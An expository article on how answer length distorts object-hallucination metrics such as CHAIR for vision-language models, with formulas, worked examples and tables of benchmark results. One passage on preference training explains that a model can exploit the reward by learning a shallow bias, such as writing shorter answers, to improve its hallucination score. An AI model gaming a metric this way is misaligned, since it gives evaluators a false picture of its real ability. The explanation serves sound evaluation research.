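# Answer length and hallucination scores in vision-language models

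## How hallucination scores are counted and why length can move them

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and describe images for blind and low-vision readers. The answers often mention things that are not in the image. For example, a model may correctly describe the stove and sink in a photograph of a kitchen, then add a person who isn't there. Researchers call this error object hallucination, and the invented item a hallucinated object.

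To compare models, evaluators usually turn these errors into a score by checking every object a model names against a list of what the image contains. This score depends on how well the model tells present objects from absent ones, but also on how many objects it names, because each one is another chance to be wrong. A model can therefore improve its score by saying less. The length confound is the part of a difference in scores that comes from answer length rather than from the ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

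In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) define object hallucination as the mention of an object that is absent from the image. They add that leaving out an object that is present could also count as hallucination, but that current research puts less emphasis on it. Most of the length problem follows from that imbalance, since hallucination scores penalize false mentions but usually not omissions.

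### From a caption to a score

The best-known hallucination score is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) for the captioning systems of the time, and it is still used. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as a measure of robustness and explainability.

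CHAIR scores captions of photographs from COCO, a large Microsoft dataset in which annotators have outlined and labelled objects from 80 everyday categories and other people have written reference captions. A program splits the model's caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a mention of the category "person". Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* that "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" must all map to "dog", because otherwise a model that writes "dog" would be wrongly penalised when the human caption says "puppy". Two-word names also need care, since "hot dog" must not count as a mention of "dog".

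The program also needs a list of what the image contains, which Rohrbach and colleagues build from both the outlined objects and the human captions because each source misses some objects. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, while caption writers call all of these "table". Caption writers often leave out objects that the annotators outlined. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, the hallucination rates were too high.

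What remains is a comparison of the two lists. Each naming of an object in the caption is one object mention, and a mention is hallucinated if its category is not on the image's list. CHAIR then comes in two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

In CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s, *i* stands for "instance" and *s* for "sentence". Lower scores are better for both. Dai and colleagues interpret CHAIR_i as the probability that an object the model names is a hallucination.

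In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, the captioning system Neural Baby Talk described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph shows the woman and the phone but no bench. One of the three mentions is wrong, so CHAIR_i for this caption is 0.33, and CHAIR_s is 1 because the caption contains an error. A second system, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0 on both. TopDown's caption is more faithful, but the two captions don't show whether TopDown detected that there was no bench or its sentence simply ended before mentioning what the woman was sitting on.

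The "s" in CHAIR_s stands for "sentence". The captions of 2018 were single sentences averaging nine words, so "sentence" and "caption" meant the same thing. Vision-language models now answer in paragraphs. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) writes the formula with "captions" where Rohrbach and colleagues had "sentences". Under that reading, a single wrong object anywhere in a long description makes the whole description count as hallucinated.

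CHAIR measures something that people care about. Rohrbach and colleagues had crowd workers rate captions from five systems for 500 images, then compared the ratings with automatic scores. CIDEr, a standard score for the similarity between a caption and human captions, had a correlation of 0.282 with the ratings. Adding the caption's freedom from hallucination (1 minus CHAIR_s) raised the correlation to 0.321. The gain is modest, and it may not hold for paragraphs because each caption was one short sentence.

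CHAIR also has a narrow vocabulary. It counts an object outside its 80 categories as neither a correct mention nor an error, whether the object is real or invented. Dai and colleagues widened the list for a second dataset, NoCaps, by grouping its 600 object classes into 139 broader ones, but any fixed list leaves some objects out.

### Coverage and the newer benchmarks

Neither version of CHAIR accounts for what a caption leaves out. Coverage, also known as object recall, does this by measuring the share of the image's annotated objects that the answer names. Rohrbach and colleagues set coverage aside because captions are summaries and nobody expects them to list everything in a scene, but they ended their paper by calling for further measures that would include missed objects.

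AMBER is one of the benchmarks that report coverage beside hallucination. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images, annotated them with 337 kinds of object (background items such as floors and carpets among them) and gave every model the same instruction, "Describe this image." Standard language software picks out the nouns in the answer and keeps those that are on AMBER's list of objects. Let R be the objects that remain, A the objects annotated in the image, and H a further set of objects that are absent but that annotators thought a model was likely to imagine. AMBER's four scores for one answer are then:

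CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| ÷ |R|, the share of the named objects that are hallucinated

Cover = |R ∩ A| ÷ |A|, the coverage

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, otherwise 0

Cog = |R ∩ H| ÷ |R|, the share of the named objects that are on the list of likely inventions

Wang and colleagues describe an ideal answer as one that minimizes hallucination without giving up much coverage. But their headline figure, the AMBER Score, averages 1 minus CHAIR with a score from yes-or-no questions and leaves out Cover, so a model can lose coverage without lowering its AMBER Score. Reporting CHAIR, Cover, Hal and Cog together is more informative, because fewer errors at the same coverage are hard to attribute to the model saying less. *Attention Reallocation* (2025), for example, presents a method that lowered CHAIR, Hal and Cog in most of the settings tested, with Cover equal to or above that of the comparison methods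 on most models.

AMBER's CHAIR is similar to CHAIR_i, but Wang and colleagues score each answer separately and then average the scores, while CHAIR_i pools the mentions from all captions before dividing. For example, if one answer names a single object correctly and another names nine objects, three of them hallucinated, pooling gives three errors in ten mentions, or 30%. Averaging gives the mean of 0% and 33.3%, or 16.7%. A short answer counts as much as a long one in the average, but much less in the pool. AMBER's formula is also undefined for an answer that names nothing on the list, because it would divide by zero.

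The parser also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that it may take "orange" for a fruit when the model meant a colour, and that it can extract a hallucinated "water" from "water bottle". Such mistakes are more likely in longer answers because they contain more words, so some of the hallucinations counted against a long answer may be parser errors.

Object HalBench stays closer to the original CHAIR. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran it on 300 COCO images with eight different requests for a detailed description. They used ChatGPT to extract the objects from the answers because they found that it missed fewer objects and made fewer mistakes than word matching. They report a mention-level rate, which is the number of hallucinated mentions divided by all mentions of COCO objects, the same as CHAIR_i. They also report a response-level rate, which resembles CHAIR_s but only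 includes answers that name at least one COCO object. An answer that names no objects improves the score under CHAIR_s because it counts as free of hallucination, whereas Object HalBench excludes it. Naming nothing therefore no longer counts as a success, but an answer that correctly names just one object still does.

POPE, from Li and colleagues, replaces free description with yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the image. Researchers still use it. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), for example, ran it on 1,500 images.

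### How training can change the length of an answer

Differences in length matter partly because many attempts to reduce hallucination retrain the model, which can change how much it says. A common approach is preference training, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers to the same image and prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCM-DPO* that this is convenient mainly because someone only has to decide which answer is better, not write a perfect one.

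The usual technique is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from two copies of the model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed while the other learns. For an image m, a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | m, x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | m, x)] − β log [π(y_l | m, x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | m, x)] )

Here π is the probability that the learning copy assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the reference, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developers set. Each logarithm measures how much the learning copy's probability for an answer has risen or fallen since training began. The loss falls when the learning copy shifts towards the preferred answer more than towards the rejected one.

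The model learns from whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, because the formula has no term for whether an answer describes the image correctly. Yu and colleagues divide that difference into three parts: the behaviour people want, a shallow bias that accompanies it in the data, and random variation in wording. A model that learns the shallow bias exploits the reward. Their example of such a bias is the frequent use of particular words, but length fits equally well. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be shorter, a model can reduce its loss by writing shorter answers, and its score will improve on a benchmark that counts false mentions.

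Yu and colleagues tried to keep such biases out by having annotators correct only the wrong segments of a model's flawed answer. Annotators corrected 2.65 segments on average in answers of about 64 words, so most of the text in a pair was identical. Yu and colleagues also argued that simply capping the length of answers does not address the underlying problem and makes the answers less helpful.

### Three meanings of "more accurate"

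A claim that a new model is more accurate than an old one could refer to the error count, the error share or discrimination. A model can improve on one of these without improving on the others, and much of the confusion over hallucination scores comes from switching between them.

The error count is the total number of hallucinated objects. Shortening an answer lowers the count unless the dropped words were all correct, and an empty answer has a count of zero. CHAIR_s depends only on whether each caption contains at least one hallucinated object.

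CHAIR_i reports the error share, which is the proportion of object mentions that are hallucinated. This measure seems fairer to long answers, because a model that names twice as many objects can make twice as many mistakes and still get the same score.

Discrimination is a model's ability to tell which objects are in the image and which are not. It covers every object the model could be asked about, including those it never mentions. A model with better discrimination can name more real objects for the same number of false ones, or the same number of real objects with fewer false ones.

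A lower error count or error share can be worth having even if the model's discrimination has not improved. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study by MacLeod and colleagues in which some visually impaired people preferred fuller automatic captions and others preferred correct ones. For the second group, a brief, reliable caption is better. But shortening captions to make them more reliable changes what appears in the output and may not change what the model can recognise.

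### The effect in numbers

Two examples with invented error rates show how far length alone can move the scores. The results follow from those rates by arithmetic.

Take a model whose every object mention is wrong with the same probability p, whatever else is in the caption. A caption with n mentions will contain np hallucinated objects on average. CHAIR_i is np divided by n, which is p, so length has no effect on it. The chance that all n mentions are right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and therefore

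CHAIR_s = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each mention has a 10% chance of being wrong (p = 0.1), a caption with two mentions has a 19% chance of containing an error, and a caption with eight has a 57% chance. CHAIR_s triples even though the model is equally reliable per mention. A model that names eight objects would need an error rate of 2.6% per mention to match the CHAIR_s of a model that names two objects and gets one in ten wrong.

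The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. In the AMBER tests, Wang and colleagues found hallucinations in 30.7% of the answers from GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, and in 23.6% of those from Alibaba's Qwen-VL. But a smaller share of the objects GPT-4V named were hallucinated (4.6% against 5.5%), and it covered 67.1% of the annotated objects, compared with 49.4% for Qwen-VL. The two models differ in far more than how much they say, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

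The formula probably overstates the effect for real captions, because errors come in clusters. Rohrbach and colleagues saw one hallucination lead to another, as when a model that invented a dog then invented a frisbee. Yu and colleagues found that 75% of GPT-4V's hallucinations were in 45.6% of the answers that had any. Clustered errors affect fewer captions, so CHAIR_s rises more slowly with length than it would if each error were independent. If all of a model's errors fell in the same tenth of its captions, CHAIR_s would stay at 10% however long the captions became.

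CHAIR_i holds steady at p as captions get longer only if a model's later mentions are as reliable as its earlier ones. Models tend to mention obvious objects first and doubtful ones later, and several studies have found that errors are more common towards the end of a caption.

In the second constructed example, errors become more likely with each mention. The model's first mention is wrong 2% of the time, its second 5%, its third 10%, its fourth 20% and its fifth 30%. Each mention names a different object, and errors are again independent. If the model stops after two mentions, its CHAIR_i is the average of 2% and 5%, which is 3.5%, and its CHAIR_s is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. If it continues to five, CHAIR_i rises to 13.4% and CHAIR_s to 53.1%. The longer caption scores far worse on both measures, but it names 4.33 real objects on average, compared with 1.93 for the shorter one. The last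 three mentions add 2.4 real objects and 0.6 false ones, which many users would consider worthwhile.

The model's discrimination is the same in both captions. It is equally reliable on each object, and the captions differ only in where it stopped. The third row of the table below adds another invented model, whose error rates (1, 2.5, 5, 10 and 15%) are half the first model's at every position.

| Constructed model | Object mentions | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Real objects named, on average |
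|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original error rates, stops early | 2 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 1.93 |
| Original error rates, continues | 5 | 13.4% | 53.1% | 4.33 |
| Half the error rates, continues | 5 | 6.7% | 29.9% | 4.67 |

The model in the bottom row is better at telling present objects from absent ones at every step, but it scores worse than the model in the top row on both versions of CHAIR. Someone choosing between them by hallucination score would pick the weaker model. When both stop after the same number of mentions, the better model has the lower CHAIR_i, at 1.75% against 3.5% after two mentions and 6.7% against 13.4% after five. This is why evaluators use length-matched comparisons, which compare models on answers of equal or nearly equal length. Low coverage would also have been a warning sign, since the model in the top row names fewer than half as many real objects as the other two.

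How much this happens in practice depends on how much the answers differ in length. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between average caption length and hallucination rate among their 2018 systems, but the captions were only around nine words long, so a link would have been hard to detect. Wang and colleagues cut longer answers off at different points and scored what was left. Both Cover and Hal tended to rise as more of the answer was kept. Part of that rise is built into the scores. Adding words to an answer can't remove an object it has already named, so neither score can fall for a given answer as the cut moves later. The error share, however, can fall as an answer grows if the later mentions are more reliable than the earlier ones, so only measurement can show whether it rises.

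## The same models with short and long captions

In 2023, two groups of researchers scored the same vision-language models on short and long captions, without retraining them in between, and published the caption lengths with the scores. Most of the models scored much worse on the longer captions.

### Five models and two prompts

Li and colleagues had five models caption 2,000 COCO photographs with two different prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". Most people would take these as the same request, but most of the models responded to them very differently. LLaVA, an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model, wrote 64 words on average for the first prompt and 91 for the second. MiniGPT-4 went from 25 words to 116. (Li and colleagues don't give the unit of length, but it is probably words.)

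In the table below, the number before each arrow is for the "short caption" prompt and the number after it is for the "brief description" prompt. CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s are percentages.

| Model | Average length | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_s expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 | 42.8 |
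| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 | 47.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 | 37.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 | 3.3 |

InstructBLIP provides a rough check on whether caption length or prompt wording affected the scores. Its captions stayed at about eight words under both prompts, and its scores barely changed. The four models that wrote longer captions under the second prompt all scored worse on both versions of CHAIR.

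The last column is calculated with the earlier formula for CHAIR_s, which assumes a constant error rate and independent errors. The calculation also assumes that a model's longer captions name objects at the same rate per word as its shorter ones. If captions become k times as long, the share without any hallucinated object becomes the old share raised to the power k. For LLaVA, 67.3% of the shorter captions had no hallucinated objects and the longer captions were 1.41 times as long, so the expected share is 0.673^1.41, or 57.2%, and the expected CHAIR_s is 42.8%.

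LLaVA's measured CHAIR_s was 62.7%. On these assumptions, the extra length would explain about 10 of the 30 points by which the score rose if the error rate per mention had stayed the same. The other 20 come from a higher error rate per mention, which also shows in CHAIR_i. The same model described the same set of photographs under both prompts, so the longer descriptions probably went on to objects that LLaVA was less able to identify correctly.

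MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4 scored below the calculated figure even though their CHAIR_i rose too. Their longer captions may have named fewer objects per word, or their errors may have clustered in the same captions. The number of objects per caption would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues didn't publish it.

The prompt also changed which model scored better. mPLUG-Owl had a lower CHAIR_s than LLaVA with the "short caption" prompt (25.4% against 32.7%) and a higher one with the "brief description" prompt (76.8% against 62.7%). Each time, the model with the longer captions had the worse score. LLaVA's CHAIR_i was 0.6 points better than MultiModal-GPT's with the first prompt and 0.6 points worse with the second. Li and colleagues cite this reversal as a sign that CHAIR is unstable, but the gaps are small and reported without margins of error, so it could be chance.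 The reversal between LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl is much larger.

Models that wrote longer captions didn't always score worse. MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest captions but had the second-lowest CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s. Its CHAIR_s was 31.5% at 116 words, slightly better than LLaVA's with captions about half as long.

Length also complicates the paper's main finding, that these models hallucinate more than earlier, smaller captioning systems. Li and colleagues compare LLaVA's CHAIR_s of 32.7% with 13.0% for OSCAR, a 2020 system. They took OSCAR's score from Dai and colleagues and don't report the length of OSCAR's captions. LLaVA's CHAIR_i was also higher (10.5% against 7.1%), but that could also reflect longer captions.

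Li and colleagues also gave LLaVA four prompts that each asked for a short response. CHAIR_i was 10.5% for a "short caption", 11.6% for a "short textual summary", 14.6% for a "concise description" and 18.8% for a "brief description". Changing a few words of the prompt could therefore nearly halve LLaVA's CHAIR_i. Li and colleagues concluded that CHAIR was too sensitive to prompts and caption length, and proposed POPE's yes-or-no questions as an alternative.

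### From two words to a hundred

InstructBLIP looked like the most reliable model in that test, but its captions were also by far the shortest under both prompts. In *HallE-Switch*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested a smaller version of it with both short and long captions. When they scored it with CHAIR, its captions averaged 2.3 words and 0.8 objects, and 1.4% of them contained a hallucinated object. Some captions therefore named no object, which lowers the CHAIR_s score because such captions can't contain a hallucinated one. On CCEval, which they designed for detailed captions, the model's captions averaged 108 words and 8 objects, and 72% of them contained a hallucinated object.

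CCEval starts with 100 images from Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs whose contents crowd workers annotated in detail. Each model gets a prompt to describe each image in detail. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, then lists the objects in each caption, leaving out duplicates and places such as "office" or "dining room". Next, GPT-4 compares this list with the annotated objects, and any listed object without a match counts as hallucinated. The matching instructions allow for differences in wording, so "backpack" matches "bag" and "sedan" matches "car", but "traffic light" doesn't match "street light". Finally, GPT-4 identifies the annotated objects that the caption left out.

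CCEval uses these steps to compute CHAIR_i, CHAIR_s and coverage, and reports them with the average number of words and objects per caption. GPT-4 removes duplicates, so CHAIR_i in CCEval is the share of distinct objects that are hallucinated, not the share of all object mentions.

Zhai and colleagues describe the captions as balanced in length, but their main method was to give every model the same prompt. This worked for the four models they compared because all four had learned to write detailed captions from similar training data. For other models, they suggest adjusting the prompt or setting a minimum and maximum length. They add that exact balance isn't realistic and that some models, such as BLIP-2, can't always produce a detailed caption.

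The jump from 1.4% to 72% overstates the effect of length, because the images and the judging also changed. GPT-4 can count any object as hallucinated, not only those in CHAIR's 80 categories. Two other models wrote long captions in both tests, so their scores give some idea of how much these changes mattered. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA went from 90 words to 108, and its CHAIR_s rose from 60.6% to 79%. Shikra, which has a similar design, went from 91 words to 109, and its CHAIR_s rose from 59.1% to 83%. Their scores therefore rose by roughly 18 to 24 points when the test changed and the captions grew by about 18 words. InstructBLIP's score rose by about 71 points, so most of its increase probably came from the longer captions.

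| Model | Words | Objects | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B, CHAIR test | 90.2 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 60.6 | not reported |
| InstructBLIP-7B, CHAIR test | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | not reported |
| LLaVA-13B, CCEval | 108.0 | 9.3 | 23.8 | 79.0 | 33.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, CCEval | 108.4 | 8.0 | 22.3 | 72.0 | 29.8 |

The CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s column labels in the paper's table are almost certainly swapped by mistake. When Zhai and colleagues compare language models of different sizes, they list the same CCEval figures under the opposite headings. InstructBLIP's results on the CHAIR test are also impossible under the printed labels. It named 0.8 objects per caption, so if 1.4% of them were hallucinated, there would be about 1.1 hallucinated objects per 100 captions, which is too few for 1.7 captions in 100 to contain one.

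When captions are equally long, InstructBLIP's advantage over LLaVA on CHAIR_s shrinks from a factor of more than 40 to seven percentage points (72% against 79%). InstructBLIP's captions also have lower coverage and mention about one fewer object each, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

CCEval can still detect real improvements. Zhai and colleagues fed LLaVA the same images at resolutions from 112 to 336 pixels on each side. As resolution rose, the captions stayed at about 110 words and 9 objects, but CHAIR_s fell from 79% to 64% and CHAIR_i from 21.7% to 16%. Coverage rose slightly, from 32% to 33.4%. This pattern suggests that the model became better at distinguishing objects that were in the image from objects that weren't. However, with only 100 images, each caption moves CHAIR_s by one percentage point, so small differences are weak evidence of improvement.

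### Longer captions with a lower error share

Zhai and colleagues also trained LLaVA on datasets of different sizes, and one result runs against the usual pattern. A model trained on SVIT, a collection of 2.4 million examples generated by GPT-4, wrote captions of 297 words on average. The standard set of 158,000 examples produced captions of 110 words. Despite being almost three times as long, the SVIT captions had a lower CHAIR_i (23.3% against 25.3%) and much higher coverage (47.5% against 33.6%). CHAIR_s was higher, at 87% against 82%. (The paper swaps the two CHAIR headings here too, but lists the figures for the 158,000-example model correctly elsewhere.)

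Multiplying the number of objects in a caption by CHAIR_i gives the number that are hallucinated. The SVIT model's captions contained 18.1 objects on average, of which about 13.9 were real and 4.2 hallucinated. The other model's captions contained 9.3, of which about 7 were real and 2.4 hallucinated. The longer captions therefore had roughly twice as many real objects and nearly twice as many hallucinated ones. The gain in content was probably less than double, because coverage rose by only about two fifths. Several names in a long caption can match the same annotated object.

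The SVIT model was barely better than chance on POPE's yes-or-no questions, so its lower CHAIR_i doesn't show that training on SVIT made LLaVA better at telling which objects are in an image. A third model, trained on 80,000 examples, had the lowest CHAIR_i of the three (19.7%), with captions of 92 words.

Word count is also an imperfect guide to how many chances a model has to be wrong. Zhai and colleagues built a method, which they call both HallE-Switch and HallE-Control, that adds an adjustable layer to LLaVA. At one end of its range, the model should mention only objects it can identify in the image. At the other, it may also guess at objects that would fit the scene. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the cautious setting produced longer captions than the permissive one (134 words against 109) but named fewer objects (8.0 against 9.7). Its CHAIR_i was lower, at 20.9% against 26.6%, and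 coverage was about the same.

### The pattern in newer models

Researchers have since made the same comparison by changing the token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate. *ONLY* (2025) gives results for three models at 64 and 128 tokens. With the larger budget, CHAIR_s rose from 26.2% to 55% for LLaVA-1.5, from 31.2% to 57% for InstructBLIP and from 33.6% to 52% for Qwen-VL. CHAIR_i also rose for all three models, for example from 9.4% to 16.3% for LLaVA-1.5.

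Whether a method appears to reduce hallucination can also depend on the token limit. In the same tests on LLaVA-1.5, M3ID lowered CHAIR_s from 26.2% to 21.4% at 64 tokens but raised it from 55% to 56.6% at 128. *VIGOR* (2026) also reports results at 64 and 512 tokens, and its method yields smaller improvements at 512.

Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, met the same problem while tuning their method, ILVAD. It uses the first few tokens of an answer to work out which parts of the image matter, then increases the model's attention to those parts. With 10 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR_s of 32.6% and its captions averaged 82 words. With 5, CHAIR_s fell to 25.8%, but the captions shrank to 68 words. The calculation applied to Li and colleagues' results predicts that the shortening alone would lower CHAIR_s to 27.8%. Xie and colleagues called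 the short captions abnormal, attributed them to lost content and kept the 10-token setting despite its worse score.

At that setting, the improvement over plain LLaVA-1.5 (48.6% to 32.6%) can't come from shorter captions, because the average length barely changed. But captions of equal length can differ in how much they convey. Another method, VHR, reached a CHAIR_s of 34.5%, also at 82 words. On a separate benchmark for very detailed captions, Xie and colleagues scored how much of an image's content the captions conveyed. VHR lowered that score from 33.3 to 25.8, while ILVAD raised it to 34.8. That benchmark uses different images and merges five captions into one, so VHR's loss may not be exactly the same on the COCO captions.

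Xie and colleagues also tested a range of unmodified models on COCO images, giving each a limit of 512 tokens and the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." They don't define the unit of length, but it is probably words again.

| Model | Average length | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.7 | 13.52 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.4 | 7.58 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 144.5 | 7.13 | 24.6 |
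| Qwen3-VL-8B | 316.6 | 9.84 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 326.5 | 10.55 | 54.1 |

Alibaba's Qwen models have scored worse on CHAIR_s with each generation. Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, has more than twice the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 2025, but its captions are also 2.26 times as long. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote captions of that length and were as reliable per mention as it is now, its expected CHAIR_s would be about 47%. Length could therefore account for roughly 23 of the 29.5 points between them. This estimate is less certain than the one for a single model with two prompts, because it compares different models. The newer model is more accurate on POPE's yes-or-no questions.

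CHAIR_s can hide much of the progress between older and newer models. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model in the table, and Qwen3-VL-8B have similar scores, at 48.6% and 51.6%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's captions are almost four times as long and a smaller share of the objects in them are hallucinated. Xie and colleagues don't report coverage for any of the Qwen models, so their results don't show how many more real objects the newer models named in their longer captions.

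## Twelve models compared at equal caption length

If caption length can change how two models rank, a fair comparison needs captions of equal length. Asking models for a certain length rarely works, because they respond so differently to the same request. In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) told InstructBLIP to "Describe this image in short" and got 85 words on average. When they asked "Can you provide a description of the image?", InstructBLIP averaged 11 words and mPLUG-Owl averaged 97.

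Wei and colleagues therefore let the lengths vary and used the results to estimate what each model would score at any chosen length. Like a length-matched comparison, their method, LeHaCE, compares models at equal length, but it estimates the scores instead of selecting answers of equal length.

### Fitting a line to 25 instructions

The test covered 11 open models and one commercial model, Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision. Each model described 256 COCO photographs under each of 25 instructions, which ranged from "Describe the image in one sentence" to "Provide an elaborate and comprehensive analysis of this image". Wei and colleagues then repeated the test on 256 NoCaps images. Every model generated its captions by beam search, keeping five candidate texts at each step and returning the most probable one. Wei and colleagues let the captions run to their natural end instead of cutting them off,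 because they considered this closer to how people use the models.

Each instruction gives one point per model, made up of the average length of the 256 captions in words and their CHAIR score. LeHaCE fits a straight line through the points, called the length-hallucination curve (LHC):

LHC(l) = βl + α

β = Σ (l_i − l̄)(h_i − h̄) ÷ Σ (l_i − l̄)²

α = h̄ − βl̄

Here l_i is the average length under instruction i and h_i is the CHAIR score. The barred letters are averages over all instructions. These are the standard least-squares formulas, which give the line with the smallest total squared error in the scores.

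The slope β is how many percentage points the score rises per extra word. For InstructBLIP's CHAIR_s it is 0.531, so if captions are ten words longer, about five more in every hundred contain a hallucinated object. The fitted value LHC(l) is the estimated score for captions that average l words, which Wei and colleagues report at 20, 40, 60 and 80 words. The constant α is the score the line would give a caption of zero words. It has no practical meaning, and for InstructBLIP's CHAIR_s it is −5%, an impossible score.

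The points lie close to the line for every model. The correlation between average length and CHAIR_s was 0.91 or higher for all 12. For CHAIR_i it ranged from 0.75 for Gemini-Pro-Vision to 0.99 for mPLUG-Owl2. (These values come from the paper's scatter plots. Its text describes the correlations as somewhat weaker.)

CHAIR_i, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, also rose with length for all 12 models, by 0.5 to 2 points for every ten words. The next section covers the reasons. This rise may explain why the CHAIR_s points lie close to a straight line. With a constant error rate, CHAIR_s would flatten as captions grew, because a caption counts only once, however many errors it contains. A rising error rate counteracts that flattening.

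The table gives the CHAIR_s results on COCO, ordered by the fitted score at 20 words. The last column shows each model's shortest and longest average caption length across the 25 instructions.

| Model | Slope | Fitted CHAIR_s at 20 words | Fitted CHAIR_s at 80 words | Average lengths measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.53 | 5.6 | 37.5 | 11–100 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.46 | 6.2 | 33.6 | 17–106 |
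| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 0.23 | 8.0 | 21.8 | 11–135 |
| Lynx | 0.47 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 35–84 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.67 | 8.2 | 48.6 | 10–99 |
| VPGTrans | 0.30 | 9.1 | 26.9 | 15–103 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.32 | 9.3 | 28.6 | 17–94 |
| InternLM-XComposer | 0.48 | 9.5 | 38.6 | 13–72 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.63 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 15–106 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 0.58 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 18–93 |
| LLaVA | 0.29 | 14.5 | 32.0 | 18–112 |
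| Otter | 0.73 | 15.3 | 59.0 | 2–91 |

The ranking changes a good deal with caption length. InstructBLIP falls from first at 20 words to seventh at 80, LLaVA rises from eleventh to fourth, and Otter stays last.

### InstructBLIP against Gemini

The clearest reversal is between InstructBLIP and Gemini-Pro-Vision. Their fitted lines for CHAIR_s on COCO are:

InstructBLIP: 0.531l − 5.015

Gemini-Pro-Vision: 0.231l + 3.384

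The two fitted scores are equal when 0.300l = 8.399, at 28 words. InstructBLIP has the better score below that length (5.6% against Gemini's 8.0% at 20 words), and Gemini has the better score above it (21.8% against 37.5% at 80 words). The lines for CHAIR_i cross later, at about 41 words, so between 28 and 41 words the better model depends on which version of CHAIR the evaluator uses.

The individual measurements support Gemini's lead on long captions. When prompted for "a comprehensive and in-depth description", InstructBLIP produced 77 words with a CHAIR_s of 30.9%, while Gemini produced 82 words with a CHAIR_s of 21.1%.

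InstructBLIP's lead on short captions is much less certain. Its measurement closest to 20 words is 5.9%, at 19 words. Gemini's is 5.5%, at 20 words, well below the 8.0% on Gemini's fitted line. InstructBLIP scored better at around 11 words (1.6% against 2.3%), but with 256 images, that means four of its captions had an error, compared with six of Gemini's.

Part of the mismatch comes from a single instruction. When asked for "an elaborate and comprehensive analysis", Gemini wrote 135 words, far more than under any other instruction, and scored 25.4%. The line predicts 34.5% at that length. Because this point is so far from the others, it strongly affects the fit, making the line flatter and raising its values for short captions. Fitting only the other 24 points raises the slope from 0.23 to 0.29 and lowers Gemini's fitted value at 20 words to 7.3%. The crossing moves only from 28 words to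 27.

The reversal doesn't occur on NoCaps, where InstructBLIP has a lower fitted CHAIR_s than Gemini at all four lengths. The scores are 13.3% and 22.6% at 20 words, and 52.5% and 58.4% at 80. Gemini's slope on NoCaps is 0.60, more than twice its slope on COCO. Another pair does reverse on NoCaps, as mPLUG-Owl2 has a lower fitted score than Qwen-VL on captions of up to about 37 words and a higher one on longer captions. A model with a gentle slope on one set of images may therefore have a steeper slope on another.

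All 12 models had higher fitted scores on NoCaps than on COCO. Wei and colleagues attribute this to training, since these models are typically trained on COCO images and NoCaps images are less like their training data. The scoring may also contribute, because the NoCaps version of CHAIR has a longer list of categories, so more of the words in a caption can count as object mentions.

### How stable the estimates are

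Before LeHaCE, evaluators usually dealt with sensitivity to prompts by averaging a model's scores over several instructions. This works poorly if one evaluator chooses instructions that produce long captions and another chooses instructions that produce short ones. Wei and colleagues tested whether their line was less sensitive to that choice.

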